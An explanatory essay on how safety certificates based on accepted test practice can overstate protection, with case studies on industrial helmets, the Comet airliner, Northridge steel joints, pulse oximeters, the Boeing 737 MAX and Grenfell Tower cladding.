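# How safety certifications based on accepted practice can overstate protection, and how such errors are found

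## What a safety certificate claims and what people take from it

A safety certificate is a formal statement by a recognised assessor that a product, procedure or system met a stated requirement. Boilers, furnaces, electrical appliances and industrial helmets have such certificates. The US government has also considered them for some AI systems, in NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024). Buyers, employers and regulators rely on certificates because few of them could run the tests themselves.

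A safety certificate states that something passed a particular check. People who read a helmet's certificate, for example, infer that the helmet will protect them if a brick falls on it. Such inferences are usually reasonable, but engineering, medicine, cryptography and machine learning have all had cases where assessors carried out the accepted check and what passed protected people less than they had good reason to expect. Because the check itself was flawed, everyone who relied on it made the same error.

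Certification, as officially defined, promises little. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the glossary that two international standards bodies publish for this field, defines certification as attestation by a third party, someone who is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the product. Attestation means issuing a statement that the product has been shown to meet specified requirements, and a specified requirement is a need or expectation that someone has stated. None of these definitions mentions safety. The glossary also states that the assurance is not in itself a legal guarantee, and that every attestation has a scope, the range of objects or characteristics it covers.

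Readers tend to take more than this from a certificate. Rawie (1980), in *Economics of the product certification industry*, a study for the US National Bureau of Standards, observed that certification often implies broad approval of a product on some major aspect such as safety. One certificate can carry both meanings. In BSI's *EU Type Examination Certificate* for a range of 3M helmets, the assessor records the work done by listing the holder, two standards (one for industrial helmets, one for electrical insulation) and the legal procedure followed. The assessor also states that the helmets meet the relevant health and safety requirements of EU law, which is a claim about protection.

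### Who writes, who tests and who certifies

A standard is a published document that sets requirements and usually the methods for checking them. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write the European ones. According to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026), the experts who supply the content come from industry, public authorities, universities, and consumer, worker and environmental organisations. A CEN committee on head protection prepared the current edition of EN 397, the standard for industrial helmets, at the European Commission's request, according to the British printing, BSI's *Industrial protective helmets* (2025).

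Testing means determining a characteristic of the product by a fixed procedure. JSP's *EN 397:2025 impact testing explained*, a helmet maker's guide, describes the procedure for the basic type of helmet. A 5 kg striker with a rounded face hits the crown at 4.43 metres per second, roughly the speed of a one-metre fall, with an energy of 49 joules. The force reaching the dummy head underneath must stay below 5 kilonewtons, about the weight of half a tonne. A pointed 3 kg striker then hits the helmet with 29 joules and must not touch the dummy head.

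The certifier uses such results to decide whether to issue the statement. For most helmets in the EU, according to SGS's *PPE helmet testing*, the maker must send technical documents and samples to a notified body, a government-designated assessor, before applying the CE mark and selling the helmet.

These are separate jobs, but one organisation often does two or three of them. Rawie found that many American certifiers also wrote the standards they certified against. BSI publishes the British edition of the helmet standard, and companies in its group certify helmets. ISO writes standards but leaves certification to others. A drafting rule called the neutrality principle is supposed to keep the jobs separable. ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that a standard must be written so that a manufacturer, a purchaser or an independent body could apply it equally well. This probably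 leads standards writers to prefer quantities that any competent laboratory can measure, which are not always the ones a user cares about.

### How a method becomes accepted practice

A test, calculation or design rule is accepted practice when a profession or regulator treats it as sufficient without fresh justification each time. In the EU, a method can become accepted practice through a specific legal step. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* gives the example of a law that requires only that a toy be safe and leaves the tests to a standard. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to that standard, a maker can follow the standard to demonstrate compliance with the law, according to the British government's guidance *Using harmonised standards for placing CE marked products in Great Britain* (2025). A maker may use another method, but must then show that it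 satisfies the law. About 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards have this legal status. The 2025 helmet standard gained it in June 2026, according to Eurofins' *Personal Protective Equipment* (2026).

Elsewhere the process is looser and can happen without anyone deciding on it. Rawie describes how, in the United States around 1980, building codes required certified furnaces and plumbing, federal workplace rules required equipment approved by a "nationally recognized" laboratory, and insurers treated a certificate as evidence of safe design. Courts might accept compliance with a standard as a sign of reasonable safety, though the law on this was unsettled. Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual, two large certifiers, were even willing to test and certify products for which no written standard existed, and such a judgement is an obvious precedent for similar products.

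There are good reasons to base certification on accepted practice. Buyers can compare products. American air-conditioner makers had their products' cooling capacity rated by common definitions and test methods, which Rawie thought more useful to a shopper than each maker's unverified claims. It also saves money, because a small firm does not have to invent its own methods and one recognised test can serve in several countries. ISO's *Conformity assessment* lists less duplicate testing among the gains for trade. Standards also record experience. A designer starting from nothing would be unlikely to think of all the tests in EN 397, which requires laboratories to chill, heat, soak and artificially age helmets, and to check whether a pin can get through the ventilation holes.

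However, the saving depends on not checking each time whether the method works. If the method is flawed, every certificate issued under it has the same flaw, and correcting the method is slow. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, in The Brussels Times, reports that a new European standard takes six years on average and that the Commission wants to reduce this to four.

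### Overstatement and its neighbours

Stated protection is the level of safety that a certificate states or that its readers are entitled to infer from it. Actual protection is the level of safety that the certified thing provides in the conditions where people use it. An overstatement occurs when assessors carry out the accepted check and the thing passes, but its actual protection is below its stated protection.

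Without the word "entitled", any disappointed user could allege an overstatement, and the idea would be useless. Four other kinds of failure look similar to the user, and helmets provide examples of each.

Some standards openly state the risk that remains. EN 397 warns in its introduction that a helmet cannot always prevent death or long-term disability, so the death of a worker in a certified helmet under a falling girder is not evidence that the certificate overstated protection. The introduction also lists angled and rotational blows among the causes of head injury, and explains that the standard covers only straight blows because no rotational test method was available when the committee wrote it. Overstatement is harder to judge for rotational blows, because a safety officer who buys the standard can read about this limit, while the worker on the scaffold sees only a CE mark. Whether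 a risk counts as openly stated may depend on who is relying on the certificate, so the same certificate could overstate protection for some readers but not others.

Equipment can also fail to protect people because they use it outside its certified range. The earlier helmet standard covered protection "primarily" against falling objects, according to iTeh's *CEN/TC 158/WG 1*. JSP's *EN 397:2025 Technical Guidance* says that industrial users who wanted protection at the front, back and sides typically bought helmets certified for mountaineering, although the climbing standard was never meant for industrial work. If such a helmet fails to protect its wearer in a factory, its certificate may still have been accurate about climbing.

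Fraud involves a lie, such as a forged certificate, invented results or a claim of protection that the product does not have. The Brussels Times' *Safety shoes failing EU rules spark recalls, bans, and fines* reports that authorities fined one seller €7,000 over safety shoes that lacked the protective features in its promotional material. This case is close to fraud, though a fine alone does not establish intent. Fraud and overstatement can also overlap. If a maker deliberately designs a product to pass an honestly conducted test and then do worse in use, the maker has deceived people, and the test result also overstates the protection.

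Finally, non-conformity means that the item sold does not meet the standard it is certified to. Examples of a certificate "failing" usually involve non-conformity, and a recent one shows why it should be treated separately.

In September 2026 the European Commission reported on tests of 65 industrial helmets from shops and online sellers in eight countries. Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check goods already on sale, carried out the tests. According to The Brussels Times, 46 helmets passed and 19 failed, mostly on shock absorption. The authorities rated eight of the failures a serious risk and four a high risk. They withdrew six products, recalled two and banned the sale of one.

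Nineteen out of 65 is an alarming proportion. A worker who trusted the mark on one of those 19 helmets had less protection than people expect from the mark, and in that sense certification did not work. But the authorities found the bad helmets by running the kinds of test that EN 397 itself contains, on shock absorption, penetration, flame resistance and chinstrap anchorage, some of them after exposure to heat, cold, water and ultraviolet light. Because those tests separated bad helmets from acceptable ones, the result does not discredit the standard, but it is a reason to doubt that the helmets on sale match the certified sample.

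Such a gap can arise because certifying a model does not prove that anyone tested a particular unit of it, as Rawie had already pointed out. In the parallel campaign on safety shoes, 82% of 83 models failed when inspectors counted paperwork as well as performance, and the Commission suspected that prototypes may pass while the production versions do not. In its text on the helmets, published by Europa Press as *Pruebas de la UE demuestran que la mayoría de los cascos*, the Commission accordingly tells manufacturers to make sure that what they sell still matches the certified type. Some of the 19 may never have had a valid certificate, which would be better described as fraud or carelessness, but the standard would still not be to blame.

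The 29% failure rate may well be higher than the rate across the market, because authorities do not necessarily choose samples at random. In an earlier campaign of the same programme, on children's activity toys, they picked items because of existing concerns, according to EU Reporter's *EU product safety rules*. Laboratories can also get different results for the same product. The 2025 edition of EN 397 specifies how to measure the striker's speed so that results are easier to reproduce, which suggests that they varied somewhat before then. Such variation could explain a borderline fail, but it is unlikely to explain eight helmets that authorities considered a serious risk.

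### Five conditions

Suppose the helmet on the shelf does match the certified type, and nobody has lied or used it for the wrong job. People then reason that because helmets of this type passed the accepted check, this one will protect its wearer to the stated level. That conclusion follows only if five further conditions hold.

1. Use: the test reproduces the conditions of use.
2. Measure: the quantity tested tracks the harm.
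3. Model: any proof or calculation describes the system that people actually use.
4. Search: the assessors would probably have found a serious weakness if there had been one.
5. Constancy: the system acts the same when nobody is testing it.

For the basic helmet, the use condition is in doubt when a blow comes from the side, because the shock test strikes only the crown. Measure depends on whether 5 kilonewtons at the dummy head is a good guide to what happens inside a real one. Search depends on how many samples the laboratory hit and where, since it would miss a brittle patch between the points of impact. The other two conditions, model and constancy, matter little for a helmet. Its certificate rests on physical blows rather than on a proof that could describe the wrong object, and a plastic shell cannot behave differently because it is in a laboratory. Model matters a great deal for an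 encryption scheme certified on the basis of a mathematical proof, and a machine with software in it may not satisfy constancy.

The inference needs all five conditions, so it fails if any one of them does. Strength in one condition does not make up for weakness in another. Ten thousand more blows to the crown, for example, would improve the search but not the measure. Moderate doubts also add up. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the rest, the chance that all five held would be about 59% (0.9⁵). These numbers are only an illustration, and real conditions are unlikely to be independent. If the inference fails, the helmet may still protect very well, but the certificate is no longer a sufficient reason to think so.

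Passing the check also doesn't show whether any condition has failed, or which one. A helmet that transmits 4 kilonewtons passes a limit of 5 whether that limit is well chosen or far too high. If anything, a pass is slight evidence that the test is too lenient, because lenient tests pass more products. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a test is too lenient, and that a lenient test passes every product while a sound one passes 70%. After a pass, the probability that the test is lenient rises to about 14% (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7)).

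The same limit applies to the Commission's campaign. Repeating a standard's own tests on goods from shops is a good way to catch products that do not conform, but it cannot catch overstated protection, because it repeats any fault in the tests. The 46 helmets that passed did as well as those tests require, but putting another 6,500 helmets through them would not show whether the tests require enough.

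## Tests that do not reproduce the conditions of use

Laboratories test helmets by hitting them with a steel striker because testing them on workers would be dangerous. All safety tests replace some part of real use with something more convenient, and the use condition holds only if the replacement makes no important difference to the result. The replacement made a large difference in four well-documented cases: the cabin of a jet airliner, a welded joint in steel buildings, a medical sensor and an automatic flight control.

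### The Comet's pressure cabin

The de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in passenger service in May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so the pressure inside its cabin exceeded the pressure outside by up to 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi), about 50% more than usual. Each flight pressurized the cabin once and then released the pressure. Repeated loading can cause fatigue, in which metal cracks under a load much smaller than the steady load it could bear.

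The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) explains that British rules of the time covered mainly single loadings of a cabin. A cabin had to show no permanent deformation at one and a third times the working pressure, and its material could not reach its breaking strength below double the working pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times the working pressure and tested it to double. The company believed that a cabin undamaged by this test would not fail from fatigue in service. So did the Air Registration Board, which wrote the requirements and recommended aircraft for certificates of airworthiness.

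In 1952 and 1953 officials began to doubt this and drafted requirements for repeated loading. De Havilland repeatedly pressurised a 26-foot test section of the front of the cabin. By September 1953 the section had withstood 18,000 applications of the working pressure, and the test ended when the skin cracked at the corner of a window. The margin looked ample, because the company wanted a life of about 10,000 flights and no Comet had yet made many more than 800.

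The same result misled people after the first accident. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet services, and a committee of engineers from the airline, the maker and the Board looked for causes. They thought fire was the most likely, and their concerns about fatigue were mostly about the wing. De Havilland's chief designer and chief structural engineer still thought that the 18,000 cycles had ruled out fatigue in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900.

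Nobody had allowed for the earlier strength tests on the same test section, in which De Havilland had twice taken it to double the working pressure, besides some twenty or thirty loadings in between. Investigators later estimated the stress at the edge of a window corner at about 43,000 psi under normal pressure. The metal's breaking strength was about 65,000 psi, so doubling the pressure could not simply have doubled the stress to 86,000. Instead, the metal at the corner yielded, stretching permanently by an amount too small to see, while the skin around it stayed elastic. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin shrank back and squeezed the stretched patch. Each later pressurisation had to undo that squeeze before it could pull on the corner. The peak stress was therefore lower than in the Comets that carried passengers, which had not been through these strength tests, and the test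 section lasted longer than they did.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory at Farnborough, tested a whole aircraft and found that the real cabin had a short life. Its engineers took a Comet that had made 1,230 pressurised flights, put the fuselage in a tank, filled both with water and pumped more water into the cabin to imitate each flight. They also flexed the wings to imitate gusts. After the equivalent of another 1,830 flights, 3,060 in all, the cabin split from a window corner. De Havilland's test section had lasted about six times as long. A piece of the Elba aircraft's cabin roof, later recovered from the sea, showed signs of fatigue at a bolt hole near the corner of an aerial window.

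The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's court called the earlier overloading at least a partial explanation of the sixfold gap, but admitted that there could be no direct proof. A stiff bulkhead also closed the open end of the test section, near the critical windows, and the court's technical assessors could not say whether it made the structure stronger or weaker. Chance may have contributed too. The assessors knew from experience that the lives of nominally identical structures under high stress vary by a factor of at least nine, so chance alone could explain the difference between 18,000 cycles and 3,060. It less easily explains the twentyfold difference between 18,000 cycles and the 900 flights of the Naples aircraft.

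The same factor of nine makes the original margin look thin even without the overloading. If the one section tested was at the top of the range, the weakest cabin might fail at around 2,000 flights (18,000 / 9), far short of 10,000. De Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, told the court that he had known the earlier loading might prolong the section's life, but had thought the result high enough to allow for this. The court considered this reasonable given what engineers then knew. He seems to have recognized the right problem but had no way to estimate the size of the effect.

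The Air Registration Board decided that complete cabins had to undergo tank tests like Farnborough's, and that makers had to supply at least two airframes of each prototype, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. With separate airframes, a strength test can no longer make the fatigue results look better than they should. De Havilland agreed to use thicker skin and redesign the windows. The court recommended much wider use of strain gauges, which would have directly shown the high stress at the window corners.

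### Welded steel frames before Northridge

The Comet's designers were working beyond previous experience, but Californian engineers had used the joint that failed in 1994 for more than twenty years. It was used in moment frames, steel skeletons that resist sideways forces through the stiffness of the joints between beams and columns, without diagonal braces. Builders welded the top and bottom plates of each beam, its flanges, directly to the column and bolted on the upright web between them.

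Engineers expect a severe earthquake to damage a moment frame. They rely on ductility, the ability of steel to bend permanently without losing strength, to absorb the energy of the shaking. Because moment frames had a reputation for great ductility, building codes allowed engineers to design them with only a fraction of the strength they would need to stay elastic. The whole design therefore depended on the joint. Engineers expected it to rotate 0.015 to 0.02 radians, or about one degree, beyond the elastic range, according to Reis and Bonowitz's *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings*, a September 2000 study for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

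The evidence for this came from laboratory tests in which researchers attached a length of beam to a length of column and bent the joint back and forth until it broke. Early results were encouraging, and Californian engineers wrote them into their recommendations in 1968. According to Structure magazine (2019), the 1988 Uniform Building Code required the joint in earthquake-resistant steel frames unless the engineer proved that another connection would perform adequately. Any alternative also had to be designed for forces 25% higher. Many engineers thought that buildings with these frames were practically immune to structural damage in earthquakes and could not collapse.

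The joints tested in the laboratory were smaller than those in the buildings. In 1969 Egor Popov of the University of California at Berkeley and his colleague R. B. Pinkney reported 24 tests on beams eight inches deep that weighed 20 pounds per foot. The joints rotated by 0.046 to 0.069 radians before they failed, more than twice the rotation that engineers came to expect of such joints. No research programme before 1994 tested a beam deeper than 24 inches or heavier than 76 pounds per foot. Many of the joints that broke in the earthquake held beams 30 or 36 inches deep, weighing up to 300 pounds per foot. Depth matters because the flanges of a deeper beam are further from its centre line and must stretch more for the same rotation.

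In early building frames, nearly every joint helped to resist sideways forces, so the members could be small. As labour became more expensive, designers found it cheaper to rely on a few joints between much larger beams and columns. Computer programs that became common in the 1980s made it easy to trim a frame until it just satisfied the building code, but they did not analyse the connections.

From the 1960s, builders also moved to a faster welding process, and the wire they most often used with it made welds with little resistance to the spread of a crack. On site, a welder often sat on top of the beam to weld the bottom flange and had to interrupt each pass at the web, which left flaws in the middle of the joint. A steel backing bar hid those flaws from view, and ultrasonic inspection often missed them. Mills were also selling beams considerably stronger than specified, which made the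 welds more likely to fail before the beams.

Some laboratory specimens did share these features, and their results were much worse. Reis and Bonowitz reviewed thirty years of tests and found fractures in nearly every programme. In tests published in 1973, which used the common welding wire, four out of five specimens with bolted webs fractured abruptly, although only after considerable rotation. In 1985 Popov and colleagues tested half-size joints for a 47-storey building in San Francisco, aiming for a rotation of at least 0.02 radians with some margin for safety. Of seven sound specimens, three did very well and four failed at an average of 0.017 radians, below the target, but the researchers concluded that the design had been verified. By 1988 Popov and K. C. Tsai were calling weld fractures "particularly dangerous". Only four of their eight specimens that resembled ordinary practice had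 reached 0.01 radians.

The clearest warning came a month before the earthquake, when Michael Engelhardt and A. S. Husain published tests on eight joints with 21- and 24-inch beams, welded much as they would have been on site. Only one reached the target rotation of 0.015 radians, and all eight broke at or near a flange weld. In the same year, another group tested joints with 12- and 14-inch beams and concluded that the good reputation of these frames was justified.

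The joint stayed in the code despite this record, partly because researchers usually blamed fractures on bad workmanship, which careful inspection was supposed to prevent. But bad workmanship also occurred on building sites, so the discounted specimens were probably the more realistic ones. Researchers who urged caution did so mildly. Popov and Pinkney had advised care in applying their results to other sizes of beam, and Popov later regretted not having been "sufficiently loudmouthed" about the joints.

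On 17 January 1994 the Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles. Workers who returned to the Getty museum, then under construction, noticed strange cracks in its steel frame, which was still exposed. Structure magazine describes this as one of the first discoveries of the damage. In finished buildings, fireproofing and wall panels hid the joints, and inspectors had to strip a joint to find out whether it had cracked. Many damaged buildings had no permanent lean and little damage to their interiors. Inspectors found fractures in buildings from one storey to 26, some of which had been through only moderate shaking, and in some cases the steel had cracked before it began to yield. They then looked at buildings that had been through earlier earthquakes and found similar cracks, including in at least five buildings damaged by the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989.

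No welded moment frame collapsed at Northridge, the fractures killed nobody, and half of the inspected buildings had no damaged connections, as Reis and Bonowitz point out. The codes aimed above all to prevent collapse, and the buildings met that aim. But the codes still overstated protection, because they had allowed weaker frames in return for ductility that many of the joints lacked. A stronger or longer earthquake might have had worse results, though nobody can say how much worse.

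The code authorities withdrew their general approval within the year and required cyclic tests of joint designs. FEMA then paid for a research programme, run by a partnership of Californian engineers and universities called the SAC Joint Venture, that included more than 120 tests on full-scale assemblies. In an early series, researchers tested twelve full-size connections of the pre-earthquake type, and all of them fractured prematurely, according to *Evaluation of pre-northridge steel moment-resisting frame joints*. The earthquake prompted these tests, but they required only larger specimens and ordinary welding.

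### Pulse oximeters

A test can also use the wrong people. A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates what percentage of the haemoglobin in a patient's arteries is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger and compares how much of each the pulsing blood absorbs. To convert this comparison into a percentage, the manufacturer calibrates the device on healthy volunteers, who breathe air with less and less oxygen while a laboratory measures samples of their arterial blood.

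The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out the accepted test for pulse oximeters in its 2013 guidance. It recommended testing at least ten healthy adults, of whom at least two, or 15% of the group if that was more, should have dark skin. Accuracy was usually measured by the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the device's readings and the blood sample results. For an ordinary finger clip, this had to be no more than 3 percentage points. Hospital staff reasonably assumed that a device that had passed would be about that accurate on any patient.

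An average over the whole group cannot support that belief. Suppose a device has an error of 2 points on eight light-skinned volunteers and 4.5 points on two dark-skinned ones, with the same number of readings from each person. The overall error is √(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 4.5²), or about 2.7, and the device passes. With five volunteers from each group, the overall error would be about 3.5, and the same device would fail. These errors are invented, but they show that whether a device passes can depend on which volunteers are tested.

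The tests also differed from actual use because the volunteers were healthy. Illness can weaken the pulse in a patient's fingers and change blood flow in other ways that tests on healthy volunteers do not reproduce.

Specialists had known for years that skin colour could affect pulse oximeter readings. Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus (2005), in *Effects of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximeter Accuracy at Low Saturation*, found that oximeters read too high in dark-skinned volunteers when oxygen was low. This error is dangerous because it makes a patient who needs oxygen look well. Most doctors seem to have been unaware of it, or to have thought it too small to matter, until the Covid-19 pandemic made the oximeter one of the main instruments for deciding who needed treatment.

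Sjoding and colleagues then looked at ordinary hospital records, in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020). Hospitals often take a blood sample from a patient who is wearing an oximeter, so their records already contained the comparison that manufacturers make in a laboratory. The researchers paired oximeter and blood readings taken within ten minutes of each other. At the University of Michigan's hospital, when the oximeter showed a reassuring 92 to 96%, the true figure was below 88% in 11.7% of readings for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. In intensive care units at 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

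The records gave each patient's race, not their skin colour, which is what would affect the light, and oxygen levels can change in ten minutes. Neither problem explains very well why the gap was nearly threefold in both sets of hospitals. Even among white patients, 6% of reassuring readings missed a serious lack of oxygen. That is more than most users would have expected, and it suggests that the difference between healthy volunteers and sick patients also mattered.

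In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance recommending that manufacturers test pulse oximeters on 150 or more people, record their skin tone both on a standard colour scale and with an instrument, and check whether accuracy differs between groups. That check could reveal differences that an overall average hides. The volunteers would still be healthy, largely because it is hard to justify lowering the blood oxygen of someone already ill.

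### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification relies on assumptions about pilots as well as machinery. When a manufacturer assesses a possible fault, it asks how bad the consequences would be if the crew responded normally, and accepted guidance indicated how quickly crews could be expected to respond. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the fault was in MCAS, flight control software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft climbing at too steep an angle to the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a wrong reading could make it push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilot had corrected it.

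Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the movement, pull back, correct the trim and, if necessary, switch the motor off, using a procedure they already knew. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development, and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. On this basis, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Certification rules do not allow a single failure to lead to a catastrophe, so if Boeing had rated it "catastrophic", it could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor.

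Boeing had checked the assumption in a simulator, but the test left out most of what would make a real fault difficult to handle. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019) that Boeing's test pilots had experienced the nose-down movement that MCAS would produce, but not the sensor failure that would cause it. A failed sensor also shakes the control column to warn of a stall and sets off alerts about speed and altitude, so a real crew would have to find the trim problem among several others, some of which called for different procedures.

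There was already some evidence against the assumed four-second response time. The House Committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in an early simulator session, and had judged the result catastrophic.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX with a faulty sensor crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Its captain had countered MCAS more than twenty times before he handed over to the first officer, who lost control. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous evening. They switched off the trim motor and landed safely, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. Some crews could therefore manage the assumed response, but certification depended on nearly all crews managing it.

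In November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive reminding pilots of the procedure. In early December, its staff estimated that without a change to MCAS there might be about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The House Committee released that estimate a year later. It is hard to reconcile with the original rating, since a fault that crews handle routinely should cause almost no crashes, and it implied that the assumption about pilots was wrong. The FAA still relied on pilots for interim protection, letting the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software.

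On 10 March 2019, fourteen weeks after the estimate, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. This crew had read about the first accident and switched off the trim motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air.

Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. When the FAA allowed it to return in November 2020, its MCAS flight-control software compared two sensors, acted only once for each event and could no longer overpower a pilot pulling on the column. Pilots also had to train for the fault in a simulator. These changes made the aircraft less dependent on pilots responding quickly and correctly. The NTSB also asked the FAA to change the accepted check itself by having manufacturers consider the effect on pilots of all the alerts that a fault would set off.

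### When a simplification is tolerable

An engineer could fairly object that every test looks unrealistic after an accident. De Havilland's engineers knew that a laboratory can seldom reproduce service conditions completely, and they planned to compensate with calculation and experience. A test that reproduced every condition of use would amount to putting the product into use and waiting to see whether it failed. If certifiers had to require such a test, they would certify nothing, and people would have less protection than imperfect tests give them.

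The objection is right, and the Farnborough tank illustrates it. The engineers filled the cabin with water instead of air because a cabin that burst under air pressure would have exploded with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. They knew the water added weight, and they cancelled that weight by putting water outside the cabin as well, so the substitution did no harm.

The tank also did not reproduce engine vibration or the loads of take-off and landing. These add to fatigue, so the engineers knew that the aircraft would last longer in the tank than in the air. P. B. Walker, the head of the structures department, suggested that 3,060 flights in the tank might equal about 2,500 in service. His estimate allowed anyone using the result to correct for the omissions.

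*Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes a later test of how large such a correction might need to be. The researchers put another Comet fuselage through cycles of pressure alone, without loads on the wings. It first failed after about twice as many cycles as the earlier aircraft, and its cracks grew about a quarter as fast. With two aircraft and a natural spread of nine to one, a factor of two could easily be due to chance, and the researchers called their data meagre. They still concluded that the generally accepted simplifications probably make a structure seem to last longer than it would in service, and that designers must allow for this.

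Their conclusion suggests how to tell a tolerable simplification from a dangerous one. A change that makes the test harder than real use may waste money, but it will not overstate protection. A change that makes the test easier is tolerable if somebody has measured or bounded the effect and subtracted it from the result. It is dangerous if the size of the effect is unknown, especially if the change affects the place where failure starts. Overloading the Comet section was dangerous because it relieved stress at the corners where cracks begin, and Boeing's simulator session was dangerous because it removed the distractions most likely to delay a pilot. When nobody can say whether a change makes the test harder or easier, as with the bulkhead near the Comet's windows, it seems prudent to treat it as dangerous until somebody has compared the two conditions.

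Comparing a test with actual use is often less expensive than it sounds. The hospital records on oximeters already existed, and a full-size steel joint costs far less than a building. The comparison is harder for systems that respond to being tested, because the test itself is then one of the differences between the test conditions and the conditions of use.

A once-tolerable simplification in a test can also become dangerous as practice changes. The small beams tested in the 1960s represented the frames of the time fairly well. Over the next twenty years, designers moved to fewer and heavier beams, builders changed how they welded, and mills changed their steel, but the code still relied on the old results.

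## Measures that stand in for the protection promised

A test can reproduce the conditions of use well and still record the wrong quantity. Testers rarely measure harm itself, because harm is rare, slow to appear, or wrong to cause deliberately. Instead, they use a stand-in measure, which is easier to record and which they expect to correlate with harm. In the helmet test, the force on the dummy's head stands in for injury to the wearer.

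Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the thing it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. A good arithmetic exam has high construct validity as a test of arithmetic and much less as a test of intelligence. The name matters in certification because most people see only the name of what was certified, not the method used to test it.

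A stand-in measure is justified if it predicts the harm for the people or products the certificate covers, in the conditions they will face. It must also keep predicting the harm once people know what the test measures and work towards a good result. This requirement is easy to overlook because the evidence for a stand-in often dates from before anyone had a reason to aim for a good result.

Laboratories commonly estimate the protein in milk by measuring its nitrogen and multiplying by 6.38, which works well for ordinary milk because most of its nitrogen is in the protein. In the years before 2008, suppliers in China watered down milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical that is two-thirds nitrogen. Each gram of melamine counted as more than four grams of protein (0.67 × 6.38), so the watered milk passed the test. The melamine damaged the kidneys of infants who drank formula made from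 the milk. The fraud worked only because the test measured nitrogen instead of protein.

### Class 0 and the cladding of Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, spread over the outside of the building within hours and killed 72 people. The concrete tower had been largely impervious to fire before a recent refurbishment. The final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) explains how the building became dangerous despite regulations that people thought effective. The refurbishment had added cladding panels made of two thin sheets of aluminium around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The inquiry found that these panels were the main reason the flames spread so fast.

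The law required only that external walls "adequately resist the spread of fire". The government explained how to achieve this in guidance called Approved Document B, which many people in the construction industry treated as law. For buildings over 18 metres tall, the guidance called for external surfaces that met either a specified European class or the British Class 0. A product could qualify for Class 0 by being hard to burn throughout, or by doing well in two laboratory tests.

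The first test, from 1968, measures how much heat a product adds to a fire. A laboratory fixes a 225 mm square of the product over a slightly smaller opening in a combustion chamber, heats the front face for 20 minutes and records the temperature of the gases in the chimney. It compares these temperatures with those for a calcium silicate board and turns the difference into an index, which for Class 0 could not exceed 12. In the second test, the laboratory places a longer sample at right angles to a radiant heater and holds a small flame at one corner of the sample for the first minute. It records how far flames travel sideways across the surface in ten minutes, and Class 0 required the best of four grades.

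A panel with a polyethylene core could do well in these tests because of its aluminium. In the first test, the metal can keep flames off the plastic, which may melt and flow away instead of igniting, so the chimney stays cooler. The rim of the opening covers the edges of the sample, where flames could most easily reach the core. The second test also covers the edges, and it does not count any burning of material that has melted and fallen below the rig. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that if the core is completely enclosed and the outer material does not fail, the first test will not reveal that the core is combustible.

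Both tests were designed mainly for the inner walls and ceilings of rooms, and for the early stage of a fire, before the whole room is alight. Knowing how a surface behaves in those first minutes is useful when people are trying to get out of a room. On the outside of a tower, a fire has much longer to get through or around a thin sheet of metal. The danger then depends on how much fuel is in the wall and how quickly flames can climb it, and neither test measured these.

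The people who wrote the test standards were open about these limits. Every report on the first test must state that the results are not meant to be the sole criterion for judging the fire hazard of a product in use. The overstatement came from the guidance rather than the standards, because the guidance made Class 0 sufficient for the outer surface of a tall building. A designer who followed the guidance saw the name of the class but could easily never see the warning in the test reports.

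A reform in 1985 probably helped the measure survive. It cut the building regulations from 306 pages to 25 and moved the technical requirements into guidance, but kept most of the old tests. Because builders could now show compliance in other ways, revising the tests seemed less urgent. In 1986, 31 years before the Grenfell Tower fire, H. L. Malhotra, a veteran of the government's Fire Research Station, wrote that it might take another two or three decades to see the consequences of the more flexible system.

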